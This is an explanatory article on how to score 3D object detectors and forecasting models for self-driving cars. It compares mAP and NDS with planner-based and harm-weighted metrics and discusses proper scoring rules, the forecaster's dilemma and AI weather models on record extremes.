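A detector attaches a confidence to each box, and developers keep the boxes above some threshold. Precision is the share of those boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that have a matching box. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over object classes. In the nuScenes benchmark, a box matches an object if their centres are within a set distance, and mAP also averages over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

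A box can match an object and still mislead a planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) reports an experiment in which mAP stayed at its maximum of 100 while errors in the vehicles' headings lowered the driving score in the nuPlan simulator. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) therefore adds five errors $e_k$, for position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked:

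$$\mathrm{NDS} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{mAP} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1, e_k)\big)\Big].$$

A detector with an mAP of 0.50 and an average error of 0.28 has an NDS of (0.50 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.61. The five errors are measured only on objects the detector found, so a missed object affects NDS only through mAP.

Neither score accounts for the traffic situation. If a test set contains 1,000 cars, each missed car lowers recall by 0.1 percentage points, whether it is braking just ahead or parked far down a side street.

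### Measuring how far the plan shifts

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed measuring a detector's errors by their effect on a planner. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a human driver would go, given a map and the objects' bounding boxes from the past two seconds. The network estimates the probability that the car will be in each cell of a grid at a series of moments over the next four seconds.

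To score a detector, they run this planner on the true objects and again on the detected ones, and compare the two sets of probabilities. The result is the planning KL-divergence, or PKL:

$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{true objects}) \,\big\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{detected objects})\big).$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position after a delay $\Delta$. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher is worse.

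Suppose a planner can only stop or drive on, and there is a car ahead. Given the true objects, it stops with probability 0.9. If the detector misses that car and the probability of stopping falls to 0.1, the divergence is $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9 \approx 1.76$. If the detector instead misses a distant parked car and the probability falls only to 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002, although mAP would count the two misses the same.

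Philion and colleagues checked this on real scenes by deleting five vehicles from each. PKL got worse when the deleted vehicles were closer or faster, while NDS hardly changed.

They also asked online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. Over 75 scenes and 730 responses, people agreed with PKL 79 per cent of the time and with NDS 21 per cent. The researchers had selected pairs on which the two scores disagreed, so the result does not show how often PKL would change a ranking. Some participants' comments also suggested that they had misunderstood the task. The survey supports PKL as a description of what looks dangerous to people, but the researchers did not test how a car would drive with these detections.

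### What PKL changes in the rankings

In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) calculated PKL for every submission to the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93 over all submissions but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45. Part of this drop is expected because the scores span a narrower range. Still, a developer choosing among the best detectors would often pick a different one using PKL than using mAP.

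PKL can improve when detection gets worse. For a detector called MEGVII, mAP fell from 0.53 over all scenes to 0.37 at night, but PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. Guo and colleagues suggest that night scenes contain fewer objects and so are easier to plan for. PKL mixes the detector's errors with the difficulty of the driving, so it can't show whether a detector works better by day or by night.

They also placed phantom cars in a ring 3 metres from the vehicle. Ten phantoms gave a PKL of 217, but thirty gave only 179, perhaps because the planner stops searching for a path when none exists. The planner also isn't given the route, so at a junction it may be unable to determine whether the car should turn left or right.

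### Weighting each error by its influence

PKL gives one number for all the errors in a scene. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, instead weight the error for each road user. They fit a cost function to human driving, with terms for leaving the lane, steering or braking hard, and coming close to others. Then they calculate how strongly the cost responds to a small shift in the reported position of road user $a$. This is the gradient, whose size is $g_a$. If $e_a$ is the ordinary error for that road user, the weighted score over $N$ road users is

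$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{a} f(g_a)\, e_a ,$$

where $f$ turns influence into a weight.

In their simulated head-on encounter, the two forecasts had equal displacement errors, but the gradient was 0.90 for the one that veered into the vehicle's path and 0.21 for the one that veered away. It was 0.57 for the other vehicle's true path. They weight each error by 1 plus any amount by which its gradient exceeds the true path's, so the dangerous error gets a weight of 1.33 and the harmless one a weight of 1.

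Ivanovic and Pavone object that PKL depends on one neural planner, which makes it hard to tell whether the detector or the planner caused a bad score. Their method needs no particular planner, but someone still has to choose the cost function. In the cost function they used for nuScenes, the collision terms include only the road user who is nearest now and the one expected to come nearest. If a child is walking just behind an adult, only the adult may get extra weight.

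### What happened when the detectors drove

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested which detection scores predict driving performance. They trained eight laser-based detector designs and saved each halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 detectors. Each detector then sent its detections to the same planner, a neural network called PlanT, on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator.

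The planner-based scores were displacement errors between a plan made from the true objects and one made from the detected objects. The table shows the absolute value of each score's correlation with the driving results.

| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Planner-based, average displacement | 0.784 | 0.770 |
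| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Planner-based, final displacement | 0.703 | 0.653 |

All five scores were useful, and they take about four minutes to compute, compared with three days to drive the routes with one detector. The planner-based average had the third-strongest correlation with the driving score, ahead of the heading-weighted version of average precision. Every standard score correlated more strongly with collisions than either planner-based score did. When the researchers gave nearby objects more weight, average precision's correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, but its correlation with the driving score fell.

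Reporting the correlations to three decimal places makes the ranking look more certain than it is. With 16 data points, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation of 0.784 runs from about 0.47 to 0.92, so it is practically the same as 0.805. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the half-trained and fully trained versions of a design are not independent. The gap for collisions is wider, but it also comes from a single planner.

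The researchers also calculated every score from recordings of each detector's own drives, so a detector whose car got stuck was graded on different scenes from one whose car finished the route. The correlations might be weaker in a normal comparison, where every detector is graded on the same recordings.

The study didn't test PKL itself, so it doesn't refute PKL directly. But the planner-based scores it did test were computed with the same planner that drove, an advantage PKL would usually lack. A mismatch between planners can't explain why these scores did worse. One likely reason is that they average the shift in the plan over all frames, which dilutes brief but dangerous errors. Another is that the size of the shift doesn't measure harm.

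### A changed plan is not the same as harm

In the example with two options, PKL is 1.76 when the detector misses a real car and the planner drives on. It is also 1.76 when the road is clear but a phantom car raises the probability of stopping from 0.1 to 0.9. Unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision, but driving into a stationary car is usually worse.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, give a case where a harmless perception error changes the plan more than a harmful one. A phantom traffic cone sends a car on a long detour, while a real cone reported in slightly the wrong place makes the car swerve a little and hit it.

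They propose comparing the planner's expected penalty for each action in the detected scene with its expected penalty in the true scene. In their example, hitting a cone has a penalty of 10 and braking hard has a penalty of 5. The cone is actually off to one side, so driving on has no penalty. If the detector reports the cone directly ahead, the planner gives driving on a penalty of 10, and the car brakes.

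Suppose the detector instead gives a 40 per cent chance that the cone is in the way. The estimated cost of driving on is then 4, still less than the 5 for braking, so the car drives on. A score that compares only the chosen actions would show no error. But the margin in favour of driving on has shrunk from 5 to 1, and a slightly larger error would have made the car brake. Li and Yang base their score on such changes in the margin.

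This requires a planner that assigns explicit costs to its actions, and Schreier and colleagues point out that it does not work for neural planners such as PlanT. The score also covers only harms included in the cost function, and the planner's costs may be wrong.

### The same detections with two planners

A planner-based score can also change when developers replace the planner. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fed the same detections to the rule-based PDM-Closed and the learned Diffusion Planner. They used three published detectors, both as released and after adapting them to a new vehicle's cameras. The last two columns show the share of 16-second simulated drives with an at-fault collision.

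| Source of the objects | Vehicle mAP | Collisions, PDM-Closed | Collisions, Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 6.9% | 29.5% |
| Detector A, released | 0.029 | 25.8% | 38.3% |
| Detector A, adapted | 0.450 | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Detector B, released | 0.346 | 17.0% | 31.0% |
| Detector B, adapted | 0.446 | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Detector C, released | 0.204 | 19.9% | 26.9% |
| Detector C, adapted | 0.405 | 12.7% | 27.2% |

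Adapting detector C doubled its mAP. The adaptation cut collisions by more than a third with PDM-Closed but made no real difference to them with Diffusion Planner. The value of better perception therefore depended on the planner. mAP can't reflect that dependence, which is the best argument for including the planner in the evaluation.

The top row, however, is a problem for planner-based scores, which are based on the assumption that the plan made from the true objects is ideal. With Diffusion Planner, four of the six detector versions led to fewer collisions than the true objects did. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the drives start only a second apart and overlap heavily. Other vehicles also follow their recorded paths and never yield, which inflates the number of collisions. Even so, a planner that collides in 29.5 per cent of drives when given the true objects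 is a poor standard for judging detectors.

Developers who have settled on a planner can still use it to find the scenes where a detector's errors change the plan, and then inspect those scenes. If the planner may change, they should also rank detectors with a score that doesn't depend on it.

### Errors that the planner wrongly ignores

Suppose a stopped car and a pedestrian are both close enough to require hard braking. If the detector misses only the pedestrian, the planner still brakes hard for the car, so the miss doesn't affect a score based on the chosen action. Missing only the car wouldn't change the action either, but if the detector misses both, the vehicle doesn't brake.

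*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by listing every object that would justify the current action by itself. The method also inserts imaginary objects at different places to find where an unseen one would change the action. The system uses the results to decide which parts of a camera image to examine at high resolution. On about 98 per cent of frames, it chose the same braking action as a system that examined the whole image at high resolution, while processing about a quarter of the pixels. That figure measures agreement between the two systems, so a frame where both miss a pedestrian still counts as a match.

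A planner can also ignore a vehicle because it hasn't learned that the vehicle is dangerous. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two trained driving models, one that had learned by imitating human drivers and one by reinforcement learning. They used linear probes on the models' internal states to decode each model's predictions of where other vehicles would be. Before collisions, both models' internal signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, when a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour has at most 14 metres left.

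If developers used such a model to calculate a planner-based score two seconds before the crash, a detector would probably lose few points for missing the other vehicle. The probes are coarse, with cells 12.5 metres wide, and they can't decode information that the model stores in a more complicated form. There were also few collisions to analyse for the reinforcement learning model.

The models sometimes depended on vehicles that should not have mattered. When the researchers removed all other vehicles from the simulation, both models left the road more often, although driving should have become easier. If a planner like this were used to judge a detector, missing an irrelevant parked car could change the plan and lower the detector's score, even though the planner was at fault.

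Jeon and colleagues then edited the models' internal predictions and decoded the resulting plans from the models' internal states. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning model and 40 of 64 for SMART, a published forecasting model. Correcting a wrong prediction often made the plan safer, which supports the idea that prediction errors cause planning errors. But in some cases the plan stayed close to the real path despite a wrong prediction, so not every prediction error matters. The researchers did not test whether the edits made the cars drive more safely.

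### Judging forecasts by the situation

The same dispute arises over forecasts of where other road users will go. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) ranks forecasting failures by regret, which is how much better the car could have done in hindsight. The scenes it flags overlap only 35 per cent with those flagged by average displacement error.

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, change the score according to the situation. A network estimates the probability $P_c$ that a scene is critical, and the score is

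$$P_c \times \text{spread} + (1-P_c)\times(-\mathrm{ADE}).$$

Spread measures how widely the predicted paths fan out. In a calm motorway scene, the score mainly rewards accuracy, while at a busy junction it mainly rewards a forecast that covers many possible movements.

The evaluation used three forecasting models with one planner on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. Lower displacement error was associated with slightly worse overall driving, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.40. The new score correlated positively with driving performance, but only at 0.18 to 0.27, so it explains at most 7 per cent of the variation. Its correlations with collisions were weaker, between −0.11 and −0.16.

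Each negative correlation is across different scenes for the same forecasting model, and scenes with larger errors tended to have more efficient driving. Fast-moving traffic could produce both, so the correlations don't show that accurate forecasts make driving worse. Displacement error had almost no relationship with collisions. The test also doesn't show whether the new score would pick the best of the three models.

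Rewarding a model for the spread of its predicted paths is risky. Spread alone had a correlation of 0.61 with overall driving performance for one forecasting model but −0.59 for the other two. A model could also raise its score in critical scenes by scattering its paths, even implausibly. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to places that a vehicle could physically reach.

### Scores that need no planner

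Some researchers try to identify dangerous perception errors without running a planner. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether it is no farther away than the real object. If a truck's rear is 10 metres ahead, a box that starts at 9 metres passes the distance check and one that starts at 11 metres fails, although both are off by a metre.

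In an earlier closed-loop simulation by the same group, the collision rate had a correlation of 0.699 with mAP, 0.806 with NDS, and 0.925 with the combination of NDS and the new check. Schreier and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.903 for average precision, so the correlation between a standard score and collisions varies between experiments. The combined score's higher correlation is consistent with their finding that giving nearby objects more weight improves the prediction of collisions.

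A detector that places every object directly in front of the car would pass the geometric check, but the car would never move. The check's designers acknowledged this loophole in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), so they use the check alongside accuracy scores.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) grades each error by the effort the car would need to avoid the resulting collision. *EPSM* (2025) combines the danger of errors about objects and lane markings into one number between 0 and 1, but warns that a good score can't guarantee a safe vehicle. These scores aren't skewed by a particular planner's weaknesses, but they also can't show that a planner like Diffusion Planner gains little from better detections.

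## How should errors be weighted by harm?

Planner-based scores take their weights from a planner, so they inherit its faults. Developers can also set the weights themselves by deciding which errors could hurt someone and how much each should count. They need to state the safety claim, name the variables that determine whether it holds, set a weight for errors in each direction and choose how to combine the cases. The obvious method, multiplying the error by its weight whenever an accident occurs, rewards a model for exaggerating the danger.

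### Start with a claim

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat safety evaluation as testing a stated claim rather than finding one overall safety score. Their example is the claim that a model's forecasts of pedestrian positions are calibrated over three seconds on city routes held out from training. Forecasts are calibrated when predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 10 per cent of the places given a 10 per cent chance of containing a pedestrian should contain one.

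This claim specifies what to measure, how far ahead and on which roads. It also limits what a good result shows. As Wang and colleagues point out, calibrated forecasts don't show that the planner keeps its distance from pedestrians, and they don't predict how often a car in service will collide. They also provide no evidence about country roads or the fourth second ahead.

An average can hide a dangerous error even within those limits. Suppose a model predicts a 2 per cent chance of a pedestrian stepping out in each of 10,000 situations, and someone steps out in 200 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated overall. But if 40 of those 200 cases come from 100 situations where parked cars hide the kerb, the real risk there is 40 per cent. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking calibration separately for each type of hazard, time horizon and predicted severity.

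The next step is to name the variables. For driving, the survey lists several, including occupied space, speed, visibility and right of way. For a robot arm, it lists the state of the grip and whether an object is fragile. The score will omit any harm these variables don't capture, just as a planner's cost function would.

### Put a price on each direction of error

For a car that must decide whether to brake, the variable can be a yes-or-no event, such as a pedestrian entering its path within three seconds. A miss costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$, in the same units. If the probability of the event is $p$, driving on has an expected cost of $pM$ and braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. Braking is cheaper when

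$$p > \frac{F}{F+M} .$$

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the risk exceeds 1 per cent.

This formula assumes that braking prevents all the harm. If braking would only reduce the harm from 99 to 33, it would prevent 66, and the threshold would rise to 1/67, or about 1.5 per cent. A miss should therefore be weighted by the harm that a correct warning would have prevented.

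The weight given to a missed pedestrian relative to a false alarm can determine which model looks better. Suppose two models only give or withhold an alarm. In the same test, Model A misses 1 pedestrian and raises 300 false alarms, while Model B misses 3 and raises 50.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Total for Model A | Total for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 310 | 80 |
| 99 | 399 | 347 |
| 125 | 425 | 425 |
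| 1,000 | 1,300 | 3,050 |

Model B scores better than its rival at a ratio of 99 to 1 and much worse at 1,000 to 1. Nobody knows the right ratio precisely, so developers should publish the break-even point, here 125 to 1, to let readers judge the models by their own ratio. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, argue that the user of a forecast, not the forecaster, should choose the weights. For a car, the people responsible for its safety would choose them, rather than the team whose model is being tested.

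Errors in distance can also be weighted by harm. Suppose a metric gives a model 99 penalty points for every metre by which it overestimates the gap to a pedestrian, and 1 point for every metre by which it underestimates the gap. The model then gets the best expected score by reporting a distance that the real gap will exceed 99 per cent of the time. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, calls such a metric consistent because it rewards an honest report of one particular property of the forecast. Here that property is a low quantile, so developers have to state that they want a quantile. A model trained to report the average gap would score badly even if its averages were perfect.

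### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix pulled over at low speed in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole. The car had no passengers and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator, covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
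- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, the perception system detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it. A standard detection score could still have counted the pole as correctly detected. The report doesn't show how much the low damage score contributed, because all four conditions had to hold and Waymo changed both the software and the map. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes a later recall over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers.

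The case shows a risk of weighting errors by harm. If developers had weighted test errors by the car's own damage score, an error about the pole would have counted for little, and the tests would have missed the same danger. A metric's weights should therefore come from a different source than the car's. A minimum weight for every solid object would also limit the effect of a wrong damage score.

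### Mean, worst case or gate

After assigning a penalty to every error, developers have to combine thousands of penalties into one result. Suppose they test three models on 1,000 scenes each. Model C has a penalty of 1 in every scene, Model D has a penalty of 500 in a single scene, and Model E has a penalty of 30 in each of 20 scenes.

| Way of combining | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
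| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of scenes | 1 | 50 | 30 |
| Worst scene | 1 | 500 | 30 |
| Share of scenes with a penalty above 20 | 0% | 0.1% | 2% |

Model D ranks first by mean penalty, although it has by far the worst accident. Wang and colleagues note the same weakness in planners that limit only the expected cost, since a low expected cost can coexist with a rare catastrophe. Model D ranks last by worst scene, but that single scene may contain a labelling mistake. The mean of the worst 1 per cent of scenes is steadier, though here it still depends on ten scenes. The share of scenes above a limit does not reflect how far each penalty exceeds it, so Model D ranks above Model E on that measure.

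A gate sets the score to zero when something unacceptable happens, however good the rest of the plan is. The PDM Score's collision gate works this way within each scene, but the benchmark then averages the scenes. If 1 per cent of plans cause a collision, the average score falls by only about 1 per cent.

A gate on the whole test is stricter and has the opposite problem. A model that fails in 1 of 10,000 scenes has a 70 per cent chance of at least one failure in a test of 12,000 scenes, but only a 10 per cent chance in a test of 1,000, so developers who test more would be more likely to fail the gate. A better gate would set a maximum failure rate, such as one per 10,000 scenes, and require enough scenes to measure that rate. Developers can then rank the models that pass by their mean penalty.

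Wang and colleagues observe that a constraint violation rate has no stable meaning unless researchers specify the constraint, the time horizon and whether they count violations per scene, per kilometre or per hour.

### Grading only the disasters

Grading a model only on recordings that end in an accident is misleading, even though accidents matter most, because a model that predicts a crash every time is never wrong on those recordings. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the general problem that always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe. It cites the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official who had not warned the public, and the scientists were not acquitted until 2015.

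They demonstrate the effect with 10,000 simulated values. Each value is the sum of random noise, which accounts for two-thirds of the variance, and a part that a good forecaster can know. One forecast uses the knowable part correctly. Another always gives the long-run average. A third, the "extremist" forecast, always adds 2.5 to the first.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
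|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecast scores ten times worse than the correct one over all cases, but better on the extreme cases alone. This effect disappears when the noise is small, because a good forecaster can then predict the extremes. A test that starts half a second before a crash should therefore be less affected by the dilemma than one that starts two seconds before.

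Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they compared four models that forecast US economic growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. A flexible model with changing parameters had the best scores over all quarters. When they kept only the quarters with the weakest growth, about a tenth of the data, a simple baseline model scored better. The scores on the quarters with the highest inflation make no sense as a measure of skill, because all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

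Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this bias, but competitors can exploit the selection. Taggart imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall forecasting systems on hours with at least 20 mm of rain. If the agency grades every hour for which either system forecasts at least 20 mm, the second system's developers can raise its forecast to 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat the first system. If only the first system's forecasts determine which hours are graded, its developers can cap them at 19.9 mm and avoid any comparison.

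### AI weather models and record heat

Weather forecasting is a large real-world example of models that do better on average error but worse on extremes. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the leading physics-based model. Over all land areas in 2020, the AI models had lower wind errors than HRES at nearly all forecast lengths, and GraphCast and Fuxi also had lower temperature errors at most lengths.

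The researchers then selected the moments when the weather at a grid point broke the record for that month, set between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. HRES had lower errors on these records than all the AI models at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low during record heat, and their error grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the old record.

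Selecting cases by outcome in this way leads to the forecaster's dilemma, because HRES could have scored better simply by predicting extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they got the same result when they repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast exceeded the old record. HRES also predicted roughly the right number of records, and at any given share of records detected, it raised fewer false alarms than the AI models. These checks rule out overpredicting extremes as the main explanation for its advantage.

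The study covers only 2018 and 2020, and one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring grid points, so the number of independent events is much smaller than the number of records counted. According to heise online's *Conventional weather models predict extreme events better than AI models*, newer AI systems such as Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 are at least as accurate as physics-based models in general, but the study didn't test them on records.

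### Why a weight on the outcome distorts probabilities

A less drastic approach keeps every case but gives accidents more weight. This can still reward exaggerating the risk, even if the unweighted metric is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected result to a forecaster who reports the true probability. Under one such rule, the logarithmic score, a model that reports a collision probability of $q$ receives a penalty of $-\ln q$ when a collision occurs and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it doesn't.

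Now multiply the penalty by $w$ whenever a collision occurs. With a true risk of $p$, the expected penalty is

$$-\,w\,p\,\ln q \;-\; (1-p)\ln(1-q) .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives the best report:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p} .$$

The weight multiplies the odds in the best report. With a true risk of 1 per cent and a weight of 99, the odds go from 1 to 99 to even, so the best report is 50 per cent. Squared error gives the same answer. Lerch and colleagues state the general result, from earlier work by Gneiting and Ranjan, that multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper, and the best report is then proportional to the weight times the true probability.

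The inflated probability causes harm when a planner uses it without correcting it, for example by comparing it with the 1 per cent braking threshold, which already includes the harm ratio of 99 to 1.

| True risk | Best report with a weight of 99 | Cheaper action | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.98% | Drive on | Drives on |
| 0.1% | 9.0% | Drive on | Brakes |
| 1% | 50% | Equal cost | Brakes |
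| 10% | 91.7% | Brake | Brakes |

The harm ratio now counts twice, so the car brakes for any risk above about 1 in 9,800. At a true risk of 0.1 per cent, braking causes ten times as much expected harm as driving on.

Developers can avoid this by weighting for harm only once. They can train without the weight and brake when the predicted probability is above 1 per cent, or train with the weight and brake above 50 per cent, which leads to the same decisions. Training without the weight is more flexible. If the car later carries standing passengers and hard braking becomes more dangerous, developers only need to change the threshold. With the weighted model, they would have to retrain it or convert its outputs back by dividing the odds by 99.

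### Weights that keep forecasts honest

Some metrics emphasise dangerous outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. The threshold-weighted score, which Lerch and colleagues also describe, divides a forecast into many yes-or-no questions. For the gap to a pedestrian, the questions could be whether it will shrink to 1 metre or less, to 2 metres or less, and so on. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the gap will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the real gap, the penalty is

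$$\int w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the gap really was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w(z)$ belongs to the question and doesn't depend on what happened.

Suppose only the questions of whether the gap is below 1 metre and below 2 metres count, with equal weight, and a model answers 5 per cent and 20 per cent. If the real gap is 5 metres, its penalty is $0.05^2 + 0.20^2 \approx 0.04$. If the gap is half a metre, the penalty is $0.95^2 + 0.80^2 \approx 1.54$. A model that always answers 100 per cent gets a penalty of 0 in the second case but 2 in the first, so the score penalises false alarms heavily. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a score of this kind again ranked the extremist forecast last, at 0.575 compared with 0.018 for the correct forecast.

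The censored likelihood score treats all safe outcomes as one. If the real gap is dangerous, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability density the model gave to that gap. If the gap is safe, the penalty is $-\ln(1-P)$, where $P$ is the total probability the model gave to dangerous gaps. The score therefore doesn't penalise a model for confusing safe gaps of 8 and 12 metres, but it does penalise it for misjudging the probability of danger.

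A related metric, the conditional likelihood score, grades only the dangerous cases and ignores $P$. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) explains that it therefore doesn't measure whether the model predicted that danger would occur. The score is also undefined when a model gives danger a probability of zero, so it can't grade a driving model that makes the serious mistake of ruling out danger to a pedestrian.

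Many models output one number instead of probabilities. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasise extremes for such forecasts, but Taggart later found one. His method splits the squared error into two parts at a threshold, and each part still rewards an honest forecast of the mean. In the table, a robot heats a pan of wax that becomes dangerous above 72°C, and every forecast is off by 6 degrees.

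| Forecast | Real temperature | Squared error | Part below 72°C | Part above 72°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 70 | 76 | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| 76 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 74 | 80 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

A developer who cares about overheating would compare models on the last column, where an error between 60 and 66 degrees doesn't count. But the penalty for the false alarm in the third row is twice the penalty for the miss in the second. Taggart interprets the score as regret averaged over many users, each of whom acts when the forecast exceeds a personal threshold. If the forecast is 76 and the real temperature is 70, users with thresholds between 72 and 76 act well before they need to.

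Emphasising a dangerous range is therefore different from penalising misses more heavily. Developers who want both must either have the model predict a different quantity, such as a high quantile of the temperature, or account for the harm of a miss when deciding how to act on the forecast.

### Do weighted scores gain anything?

Lerch and colleagues doubt that even proper weighted scores help much. They cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful way to find out which is to compare their likelihoods over all the data. This is equivalent to comparing their unweighted logarithmic scores. Weighting discards some of the evidence. In simulations that compared a correct normal distribution with a similar one that had heavier tails, the unweighted logarithmic score identified the correct forecast much more often than weighted scores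 that concentrated on the far tail.

They also found a worse problem. When the weighted region contains few or no observations, the score favours whichever forecast gives that region the lower probability. If a driving test contains no crashes, for example, a score that counts only crashes will favour a model that gives them zero probability. In one simulation with 100 observations, where extremes were common, the weighted scores increasingly favoured the forecast that underestimated them as the threshold rose.

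Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that this analysis misses the purpose of weighting, which is to ignore what happens outside the region of interest. They simulated two forecasts with equally large errors overall, one wrong about unusually low values and the other about unusually high ones. Unweighted scores couldn't separate them, but scores weighted towards high values favoured the forecast that was right there. They also prove that, for independent observations, the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful test among scores that depend only on the chosen region.

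In an example from finance, they compared two models of the daily returns of Deutsche Bank shares over about 1,500 days. The unweighted logarithmic score found no significant difference between the models (a test statistic of −0.39, where about 2 in either direction would be significant), so it would not have helped an investor worried about losses choose between them. On the larger losses, which made up 30 per cent of days, the censored score significantly favoured one model, with a statistic of 2.38. On gains, it favoured the other, but just short of significance, at −1.93.

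World models are closer to the case that Holzmann and Klar describe, since none is right everywhere. One may predict buildings well and pedestrians badly, while another does the opposite. But the warning about empty regions applies strongly here, because traffic crashes are much rarer than bad days on the stock market. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues point out that a score can only assess outcomes that the data contain. Developers should therefore collect or stage enough dangerous cases before they rely on a weighted score, and report the unweighted score beside it. Allen adds that weighted scores may detect fewer differences between models, but those they detect are easier to interpret.

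### Weighting regions of the image

For models that produce images, the simplest weighting counts errors more heavily in the parts of the picture that contain road users. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Reconstruction Quality*, tried this in software that rebuilds recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes for testing driving systems. A rebuilt scene is useful only if the driving system's object detector responds to it as it did to the original images, so the researchers compared the detector's output on both.

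Higher image quality didn't always improve detector agreement. On the same set of streets, an improved reconstruction method raised PSNR from 33.8 to 35.0 dB, but agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.489 to 0.452 for the detector YOLOv8 and rose from 0.320 to 0.348 for the detector Faster R-CNN. Correlations between image quality and agreement ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8 in absolute value, depending on the reconstruction method and metric.

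Wang and colleagues then added a second image loss that covers only the boxes where the detector found objects in the original images. With one method, this raised agreement for YOLOv8 from 0.550 to 0.672, and it also helped detectors not used in training. With another, agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.545 while PSNR fell slightly, from 33.8 to 33.3 dB, so a developer who looked only at PSNR would have rejected the improvement. The extra loss added less than 1 per cent to the training time. They gave both losses a weight of 1 and didn't try other values.

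A weighted region has several gaps as a safety metric. The boxes come from the detector, so a pedestrian the detector missed in the original image gets no extra weight. That suits the researchers' goal of reproducing the detector's mistakes, but it would be a serious flaw in a test of whether a model predicts pedestrians. If a model adds a pedestrian to an empty road, that error also falls outside every box and gets no more weight than an error in the asphalt.

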